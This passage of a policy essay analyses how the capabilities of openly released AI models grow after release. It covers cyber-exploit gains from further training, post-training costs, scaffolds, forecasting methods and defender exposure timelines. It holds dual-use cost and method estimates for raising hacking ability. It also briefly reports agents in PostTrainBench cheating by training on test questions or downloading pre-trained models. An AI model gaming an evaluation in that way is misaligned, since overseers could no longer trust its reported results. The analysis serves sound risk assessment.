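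### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai has since provided a much larger example with GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, dates the release of the weights to 16 June 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), while Interconnects gives 22 June. CAISI downloaded the weights and finished its assessment on 8 July. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release and about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

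On 14 August, 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card attributes every gain to post-training on the same base model.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete long tasks on a computer's command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% |
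| ExploitGym, two hours per task | Turn flaws into working attacks, in 869 tasks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |

The model was already good at finding flaws, and its largest cyber gains came in exploiting them. Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios reports, but the gains came faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the ExploitBench score more than doubled, which the company hadn't intended.

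All the scores in the table come from Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in high ones. Interconnects notes that results on public tests affect Z.ai's share price, and that many AI companies buy training data aimed at tests where they are behind. CAISI checked the starting point, GLM-5.2, and measured it at 21.4% on ExploitBench. That is three points below Z.ai's figure, a difference too small to explain a 30-point rise. CAISI used a simple scaffold, while Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 in Claude Code and counted an ability if the model showed it in any of three revisions of a task.

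Outside tests also suggest that the improvement was real. GLM-5.3 gained seven points on Artificial Analysis' general index and ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects on which GLM-5.2 ranked fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

The 59 days are a poor guide to how fast the hazard grows. Z.ai may have started the new training before it published GLM-5.2, and the training mostly scaled up what the company already had. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company applied its existing recipe to a larger and more varied set of practice environments. In terms of elicited capability, C(W, t, B), the gain came more from a larger budget B than from a later date t. A developer that had spent as much on worst-case testing in June might have found much of the gain before publishing the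 weights. CAISI could not have found it because it tested the model as released.

### What the training would cost an outsider

Z.ai, not an outsider, did this work, and it hasn't disclosed the cost or the training data. A rough estimate is possible from *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the first model in this line, which gives 28.5 trillion training tokens. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. If GLM-5 was similar, the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

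6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

On chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $3 an hour, this would cost about $14 million. Further training with a tenth of that computation would cost about $1.4 million. The real costs could be several times higher or lower, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and nobody outside Z.ai knows how much computation the company used. The estimates also leave out staff, failed experiments and the cost of building practice environments.

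DeepSeek has published what a similar improvement cost. In December 2024 it released the base weights of DeepSeek-V3, and a month later it released R1, a reasoning model it had built by post-training the same base. V3's chat version solved 39.2% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8%. DeepSeek reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that the computation for R1's post-training cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3. In May 2025 it post-trained R1 further and raised its score on the 2025 competition from 70% to 87.5%.

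R1 is better evidence than GLM-5.3 that outsiders could make such gains, because anyone could download R1's base model a month before DeepSeek released R1. But the reported cost of $294,000 excludes the research that led to the successful run, and an outsider with that much money would still have needed DeepSeek's methods and staff.

Outsiders who want to improve GLM-5.2 have to start from the finished model, because Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 doesn't link to a separate base checkpoint. This is probably a minor obstacle, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai as having fine-tuned GLM-5.2 itself. The model's size is a bigger obstacle. Just storing its 753 billion parameters at one byte each takes ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training usually needs several times as much memory as running the model.

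The card for GLM-5.3 lists 37 compressed versions by other people but only three fine-tuned ones, which suggests that most outsiders who alter a model of this size do so to run it more cheaply. No outsider has publicly matched Z.ai's improvement on GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence about attackers, who wouldn't publish their results, but it fits the view that training a model to improve that much is still hard.

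Some of the difficulty may be temporary. Z.ai couldn't build enough practice environments by hand, so it had AI agents build them, along with some of the programs that score the model's work. Interconnects reports that American companies have begun selling such environments to Chinese labs, so a well-funded team may soon be able to buy much of what Z.ai had to build.

### Agents that post-train other models

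AI agents could also replace some of the skilled staff. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a small base model, one chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a particular test. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests in areas such as mathematics, programming, science and health advice.

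The base models averaged 7.5%, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. But agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow skill. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's version scored 67%. Google had trained its model for many purposes, while the agent trained it for only one, as an attacker often would.

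Part of the early gain was easy to get without training. When Rank and colleagues included a few solved examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1%, only about five points below the best agent. Many of the base models' failures came from not answering in the required format.

Agents have improved a lot since then. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best result of 27.9%. In August, Z.ai reported 39.8% for GLM-5.3 and 41.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The test conditions differ somewhat, but these scores are far above what a few examples in a prompt can achieve.

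Someone who doesn't know how to train a model can also have an agent try for around $50. Rank and colleagues put the chip rental at no more than about $30 per attempt, and running Opus 4.6 on all 28 combinations cost $600 to $750 in fees, or about $25 each.

Agents' ability to improve large models is less certain. An agent that improves a 4-billion-parameter model at school mathematics may not be able to run reinforcement learning on hundreds of chips. Rank and colleagues also caught agents cheating by training on the test questions or by downloading a model someone else had already trained. An attacker who relied on such an agent might end up with a model that scores well on tests but fails in use.

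### Gains from training, scaffolding and computation

Researchers also use PostTrainBench to measure how much the agents themselves improve. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had leading models carry out a range of model-training tasks, then fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 324 of the best sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08 to 29.95. GLM-5.2, which has about 20 times as many parameters, scored 29.52 under the same conditions.

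The team came from ByteDance and three universities, none of which developed Qwen. Outsiders therefore more than doubled a published model's score on a complex task, although ByteDance is a large company. Much of the gain was in reliability. The original model completed a valid training run in only 15 of the 28 settings, while the fine-tuned one did so in all 28. Gao and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of task that they tested, so the result is little evidence of how far other skills could be improved.

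The sessions would not have been very expensive to collect. The researchers kept 324, and 56% of a sample passed the quality filters, which implies about 580 attempts. At five hours each on one $3-an-hour chip, the attempts would cost less than $9,000, excluding model fees, the final training and salaries.

A better scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance without any change to the weights. GLM-5.2 scored 31.70 on PostTrainBench in Claude Code. *TrainExplorer* (2026) put the same model into a scaffold in which one agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers for promising training methods. Other agents then try them, changing one component at a time to tell which change helped. The score rose to 39.02, almost the same as the 39.8 that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. On this task, a scaffold built by outsiders raised the score about as much as all of Z.ai's further training,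 though the scaffold does only this job and the training also improved the model at many others.

Stronger models can build scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself on one platform raised its score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scaffolds built by stronger models raised it by 0.31. Some of the best scaffolds exploited regularities in the test and handed part of the reasoning to ordinary software, so the gain may not carry over to messier work. Still, a published model can become more useful each time someone releases a better model that can write software for it.

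Training can't always replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train a model to do alone what a model of the same size does with a scaffold. The trained models performed worse, though larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's explanation is that a scaffold can carry out a long search, which a model of fixed depth probably can't do in a short answer. An attacker may therefore gain from a scaffold even after training the model as well as possible.

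The effect of a scaffold still varies a lot between models. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% with either Anthropic's scaffold or the open-source one. More recently, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, rose from 63% to 99% when its testers changed the software connecting it to the games (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*). A developer that tests an open model with only one scaffold can badly underestimate the model's abilities.

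Extra computation per task gave smaller gains in cybersecurity. When Z.ai raised the time limit for each ExploitGym task from two hours to six, GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks instead of 29, and GLM-5.3 solved 130 instead of 105. Tripling the time added 10 tasks for the older model, while further training added 76 at the two-hour limit. The extra time added more tasks for the better-trained model (25), so the two kinds of improvement reinforce each other.

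More computation eventually stops helping. AISI let GLM-5.2 use up to 100 million tokens, at an estimated cost of $46, in each attempt at a simulated 32-step attack. On average, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, a better scaffold might help it complete more steps.

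These contributions are hard to separate completely, because training often teaches a model to use more computation. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the average length of its reasoning on the competition problems rose from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens. Similarly, Artificial Analysis paid about 50% more per task for GLM-5.3 than for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety report plots performance against reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. Developers of open models could do the same, which would show how much of a gain an attacker could get by spending more on computation.

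### New abilities and ceilings

Much of what people call elicitation is arguably new training. Z.ai gave its model practice at cyber tasks and rewarded success, so GLM-5.3 may have learned skills that GLM-5.2 did not have. Such gains still count towards how far fixed weights can be improved, but they take more resources to produce. An attacker can bring out a hidden skill with a prompt or a little fine-tuning, whereas teaching a new one takes data, training environments and computation.

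The base model seems to matter a great deal even when training is extensive. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs on two base models, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Among the rarely solved problems, independent runs on the same base model mostly improved on the same ones, but the correlation between improvements on the two base models was only 0.25. This suggests that gains depend partly on the starting weights, so different teams that train the same weights may make similar gains. However, both models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and hacking may differ from mathematics in this respect.

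If the base model determines much of the gain from post-training, it may also limit that gain. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) models the final score as a starting score plus gains from fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with the total approaching a ceiling. If there is such a ceiling, a finite safety margin could remain sufficient indefinitely.

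GLM-5.3 shows some signs of a ceiling in knowledge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, only slightly above the 91.4% CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. But both scores are near the top of the scale, where the test can't register much improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, the score with tools rose from 54.7% to 62.5%. Better use of tools can make up for some missing knowledge, which matters for hazards in biology.

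There is no sign yet of a limit to improvement at exploiting software flaws. Z.ai more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks that GLM-5.3 solved within two hours, and even with six hours the model solved only 130 of 869. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench, compared with GLM-5.3's 54.4%, but GPT-6 Astra is a different and probably much stronger base model. Its result shows that much higher scores than GLM-5.3's are possible on the test, but not that anyone could train GLM-5.3 to reach them.

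### Who could reach which gain

The public is protected from some attackers because they lack the computing power for some kinds of improvement. The table uses Tse and colleagues' four categories of attacker. The costs are rough estimates, and the gains were mostly measured on harmless tasks, because few researchers publish attempts to make a model more dangerous.

| Attacker | Gain within reach | Approximate cost |
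|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | More time or a better ready-made scaffold, such as the extra third of ExploitGym tasks that GLM-5.2 solved in six hours | Tens of dollars for a long run |
| Skilled developer | A large gain in one narrow skill of a small model, with an agent doing much of the work | About $50 per attempt |
| Professional team | A large gain in one complex skill of a medium-sized model, or a specialised scaffold for a large one | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, plus staff |
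| Organisation with resources like the developer's | A broad gain like that from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | Perhaps hundreds of thousands to several million dollars in computation, plus expert staff and practice environments |

The last row's budget falls within the range OpenAI assumed for its attacker in 2025. Criminal groups with that much money may still struggle to hire the people they need, and AI agents that can post-train large models would weaken this obstacle before any other.

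Most attackers don't have to pay for the training if somebody else publishes the result. Once Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a person who could never have trained GLM-5.2 could download the improved weights for free. Training costs therefore limit who can first make an improvement much more than who can use it later.

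## Whether the growth can be forecast

A safety margin has to cover g(T), the growth in elicited capability over the T years after release. Lenstra and Verheul handled the same problem for ciphers with a formula that gives a key length for any year up to 2050. Several methods exist for forecasting AI capability, but most are designed to predict how good the next model will be, not how much a released one will improve.

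### Four forecasting methods

The oldest method uses scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A developer trains many small models with different numbers of parameters N and training tokens D, then fits a formula such as

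L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain after any amount of training, and the fit supplies the other constants. Entering N and D for a planned large model gives its expected loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But the formula doesn't show which tasks a model with that loss will be able to do.

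Observational scaling predicts scores on particular tasks, using models that other people have already trained. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, fitted a straight line from the release dates x of the leading models to a measure of general ability z. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from general ability to the score y on one test:

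z = ax + b

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cz + d)))

They measured general ability either by combining a model's scores on other tests or by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models in total. The typical error was 8 to 10 percentage points when they started from the release date and 11 to 20 when they started from training computation. However, some of the forecasts covered only two months.

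Fine-tuning a small model can give an early sign of what a larger one will do without fine-tuning. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on varying amounts of data for a task and noted when each began to do better than guessing. They then extrapolated to a model with no fine-tuning. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation could do the task.

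METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task models can complete. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard, is the model's time horizon. Plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates shows how quickly the horizon doubles. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to cyberattacks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

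As used so far, these methods do not forecast g(T). A published model's size, training data and release date never change, so a formula based on them gives the same answer in 2028 as in 2026. Snell's method predicts what a larger model will do. Testers could remeasure an old model's time horizon each year, but METR and AISI build their trends from the best models at each date.

### How past forecasts turned out

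In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast assumed one simple scaffold for every model, and the high-elicitation forecast used the best public scores. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software bugs. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of it with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold.

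| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Results by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 74% with a minimal scaffold, just over 80% at best |
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 55% | 66% | About 82% |

The 74% comes from the SWE-bench maintainers' leaderboard, and Anthropic reported the other results for its models. On SWE-bench, the high forecast was slightly above the actual score, but the low forecast was 20 points below it. The low forecast would have reached 74% only in late 2026, about a year after the actual result.

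The forecasts also overestimated how much a good scaffold would add. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation, but the actual gap was about seven. Developers had probably trained newer models to do much of what scaffolds had done for older ones. The gain from a scaffold on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on another.

On Cybench, which is closer to a real hazard, both forecasts were too low. The central forecast for a score of 90% was December 2026, with a 95% range starting in April. But in February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge with 30 attempts. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because nobody had yet put much effort into elicitation on Cybench and their method left out the new reasoning models.

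Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. METR originally estimated that time horizons for software tasks doubled every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted time horizon one to three months early. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that the software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

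These errors are not independent, so they don't prove that forecasters will always be too cautious. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Several forecasts may therefore have failed because of that one invention.

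The invention also reached different companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If that is right, a forecaster who extended Anthropic's trend in the summer of 2025 would have missed a speed-up that had already happened at OpenAI. A forecast for an open model may miss a similar speed-up if the model's developer has not yet applied a method that rivals already use.

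### What pretraining loss can predict

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. A forecast made in February by extending the old line would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 by December, whereas the new line gives 0.13.

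It is unclear whether the faster pace will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks progress is accelerating, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

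Even an accurate forecast of loss would miss much of the growth in a published model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Outsiders can apply reinforcement learning to weights they have downloaded, so a publisher needs to forecast this kind of growth.

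Faster pretraining could still affect old models indirectly, by producing stronger teachers for distillation and better agents for building scaffolds.

### A margin for 24 months

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued for 24 months, the length would grow by a factor of

2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34

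Whether the growth can be forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by the company Lyptus Research.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 8 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19 times |
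| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 34 times |
| AISI's reading of METR's data, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 52 times |

To turn growth into a margin, a developer needs a red line measured in the same unit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets a higher risk tier for a model that succeeds half the time at cyber challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Under AISI's November 2025 estimate, a developer planning for 24 months of growth could publish a model with a time horizon of up to an hour. Under the February 2026 estimate, the limit would be 14 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would exceed that limit, since it manages 16-minute tasks even at the stricter 80% standard.

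Three months of new data cut the permitted horizon by a factor of four. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI also warns that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

### From a trend to one set of weights

A factor of 34 would be the wrong margin for a published model even if AISI's trend continued exactly. The trend tracks the best model at each point in time, so it includes gains from new base models, which don't improve old weights. It also includes gains from better post-training, some of which outsiders could apply to an old model. But it leaves out most gains from scaffolding and extra computation because, to keep results comparable, AISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says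 the token limit understates what models can do.

Let s be the share of the trend's doublings that outsiders could reproduce on a fixed set of weights. Over 24 months, post-training then multiplies the time horizon by 2^(s × 24/4.7), which is 2.4 if s is a quarter and 5.9 if s is a half. Scaffolding and computation add further gains.

Nobody has measured s, and it probably changes. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, which suggests that OpenAI's progress then came almost entirely from post-training. That would make s high, although the work may have cost far more than most outsiders could afford. Since early 2026 pretraining has contributed more, so s has probably fallen. We may therefore be able to infer less about old weights from a faster trend at the frontier than we could from the slower one.

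Gains from extra computation are easier to forecast. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 with different amounts of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by about the same amount, with no plateau. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, a fixed budget will buy ten times as much after five years, and a developer can measure today what that would add. The estimate could still be too high for a particular model. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack.

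### Re-testing old weights

The most direct way to estimate g(T) is to retest old weights with new methods. Several groups have done parts of this work. AISI runs open and closed models on the same tasks and records what each run costs, but it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open ones. METR's *Notes* measure time horizons with two commercial scaffolds and survey ways to compare agents as spending changes. TrainExplorer's developers used a new scaffold to raise GLM-5.2's score on a test that other researchers had already given it, but that is a single comparison rather than a series.

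Casper and colleagues write that the gap between an open-weight model's advertised capabilities and what simple changes can add is "not well understood." They also note that the field has no standard tests for modified models and that testing thousands of them would need new infrastructure.

A testing programme could start with a dozen open models of different sizes and ages and attack each one every six months. Three runs per model would separate the causes of growth:

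1. Repeat the original attack exactly, to check that the test still gives the same result.
2. Repeat it with as much computation as the original budget now buys.
3. Use the best current method with the same amount of computation as in the second run.

Suppose the scores are 40, 43 and 52. Cheaper computation added three points, and better methods added another nine. The testers should use private tasks, because a new method may come with training data that includes published answers. They could publish how much a score rose without describing the attack that raised it.

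Recording the cost would let developers express growth in bits, as cryptographers do, with one bit for each halving of the cost. Suppose the cheapest attack that brings a model up to a fixed score cost $800,000 at first and $200,000 after 16 months. The cost has halved twice, so attackers have gained two bits in 16 months, or 1.5 bits a year. If the average over twelve models is also 1.5 bits a year, a developer with a margin of six bits might expect it to last four years.

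But the next model may not be average. If the rates for individual models have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits a year, a cautious developer could add two standard deviations to the average and plan for 2.5 bits a year. The margin then lasts 2.4 years. It would be a mistake to use the uncertainty of the average instead, which is only about 0.14 bits a year here, because a developer publishes one particular model. (The scores, costs and rates are invented.)

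The programme would be expensive, but a government could afford it. If each attack cost $294,000, the amount DeepSeek reported for R1's post-training, testing twelve models twice a year would cost about $7 million a year, plus staff. Testers can still download open models from 2024, so they could get two years of history almost at once by comparing today's results with those from the time of release.

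### Why key lengths are easier to forecast

In cryptography, an attack is precisely defined. The attacker finds the key, and anyone can check that it works. The hazard of a model covers many different attacks, and AISI says its tasks test only some of the skills that a real attack needs. A forecaster can therefore predict the test results correctly and still misjudge the harm.

The work needed to attack a cipher is also measured in a common unit, the number of operations. Token limits are a poor substitute because, at advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

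Finally, cryptographers had a long record to extrapolate from, about 25 years for factoring, while AISI's trend for reasoning models covered a little over a year. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it didn't depend on one odd result. But it was still very different from the estimate made three months earlier.

AI testers also run out of hard tasks, a problem cryptographers can avoid by using a longer key. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR is also finding models' abilities in AI research harder to measure.

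### Review dates and sudden jumps

A forecast can be useful for setting a review date even when it is too rough for a five-year margin. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and the red line is at eight hours, which is three doublings away. Three doublings take 24 months under AISI's slower estimate and 14 months under its faster one. A developer that schedules its next worst-case test for month 7 will run it before the forecast crossing under either estimate, and can use the result to correct the estimates if they are wrong.

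A review after release can't bring back the weights, but a developer that finds unexpected growth in the hazard can warn defenders, stop offering downloads and hold back its next model. It can also use forecasts before release to reject the clearest cases. If a model would cross the red line within a year on every plausible estimate, the developer can decide against release without knowing which estimate is right.

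Planning with trends makes more sense if progress is fairly regular. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the cyber capabilities of today's leading models follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum represents large AI developers, which have an interest in appearing predictable. Still, CivAI found that progress was one to three months ahead of METR's original trend, which is a small error for someone planning a year ahead.

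Results on individual tests have been much less regular. After Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, the institute built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

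Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50. It also reports that AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. An attacker with downloaded weights could also switch off the safeguards, but would not have the other two advantages.

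Part of the jump may come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can hide steady progress until a model completes every step. AISI also compared different models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show that one set of weights can improve so abruptly.

Other results suggest that capabilities can rise sharply starting from fixed weights. GPT-6 Astra improved sharply at unfamiliar games with new software connecting it to them, and GLM-5.2 improved sharply at exploiting flaws after further training. A trend fitted to earlier attempts to elicit either model's capabilities would probably have missed these gains.

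A developer could add an allowance for jumps to the forecast, but there are too few past cases to estimate it well. Suppose a method as important as reasoning appears at random, once every two years on average. The chance of at least one appearing is 22% over six months, 63% over two years and 92% over five. A forecast from the existing trend is therefore reasonable for a review in six months. If the weights have to stay below a red line for five years, the developer should expect at least one improvement that the trend does not include, and it may matter more than all the gradual progress over that period.

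## Whether defences can be ready in time

A forecast of when a published model will reach a given capability can be wrong by many months, and one new method can invalidate it. The harm from a model also depends on how many targets are still vulnerable when attackers reach that capability, so a developer needs to know how quickly defenders can prepare as well as how quickly the hazard may grow.

### Migrating everything except the weights

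Nobody can replace the weights on an attacker's disk the way users replace a weakened cipher, so defenders have to change the systems that the attacker could use the model against. Software makers repair flaws and owners install the repairs, network operators isolate machines that nobody can repair, and companies that make DNA to order learn to recognise dangerous sequences.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. An article in Lawfare argues that policy should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by tightening security in government and private systems. If we treat tightening security as a migration, we can compare the time it takes with the time available, as Mosca's inequality does for encryption.

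In one respect, migration works better against the hazards of open-weight models than it does in cryptography. A hospital that repairs its servers is safe from attacks on the repaired flaws, however many people have the model, whereas changing its cipher can't protect files that an attacker has already copied. Defenders against open-weight models therefore only have to finish before the hazard arrives, without allowing extra years for files that must stay secret.

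The harder part is that when a developer publishes a model, it sets a deadline for work that thousands of other organisations must do. The developer has never dealt with these organisations, and some of them won't know they have a deadline. By contrast, an organisation that is slow to replace its cipher mostly endangers its own data.

### Counting the months of exposure

Count in months from the day the developer makes its release decision:

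- d is the delay before it publishes the weights.
- z is the further time until better elicitation carries the model over a harmful level.
- y is the time until defences are ready.
- b is the time until an equally hazardous model is downloadable anyway.

The model becomes harmful in month d + z. The release stops making a difference when defences are ready or when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, whichever comes first. The exposure that the release adds is therefore

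E = max(0, min(b, y) − (d + z))

Suppose z is 2, b is 6 and y is 12. The table shows the effect of three different delays.

| Delay before publication | Month in which the model becomes harmful | Exposure the release adds | Total exposure until defences are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Two weeks | 2.5 | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Four months | 6 | None | 6 months |

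In the last row, the release adds no exposure, but attackers can still download a harmful model for six months before defences are ready. The developer has only made sure that someone else's model would have caused the same exposure.

Two developers can jointly cause this exposure even when neither release adds to it on its own. Suppose both have equally hazardous models and plan to publish in month 4. Each expects the other's model to become harmful in month 6, so each sets b at 6 and finds that its own release adds no exposure. If both waited until month 10, their models would become harmful in month 12, just as defences were ready, and there would be no exposure. As with the ratchet, each developer calculates correctly, but the result is still bad for everyone.

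A shrinking lag between developers similarly makes each release look less harmful, because defenders have less time. If b falls from 8 months to 5, an immediate release adds 3 months of exposure instead of 6, but the exposure that would have occurred without the release rises from 4 months to 7.

By adding z to d, the formula also assumes that work on the harmful method starts only after publication. That is reasonable if the method is further training of these particular weights. If the method is a general tool that people would build anyway, they can build it during the delay, and the model becomes harmful in month max(d, z). With the same numbers, a two-week delay then achieves nothing, because the tool is ready in month 2 either way. A four-month delay still leaves two months of added exposure.

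Hazard also builds gradually, and so does the readiness of defences. Some systems are safe within a week and others never will be, so y is better thought of as a curve than a date.

### How soon the model becomes harmful

If a model is already over the harmful level when it is published, z is zero. Among other models, the clearest case is GLM-5.2, which its developer, Z.ai, made much better at hacking within 59 days of publishing it. That is close to the two months assumed above, although Z.ai had its own methods and staff and may have started before publication.

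In about the same time, a small outside team at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the web browser Firefox in an experiment (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The team published its results on 30 October, nine weeks after the model's weights came out. It had spent more than $100,000, which included building a realistic test environment. After that, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation.

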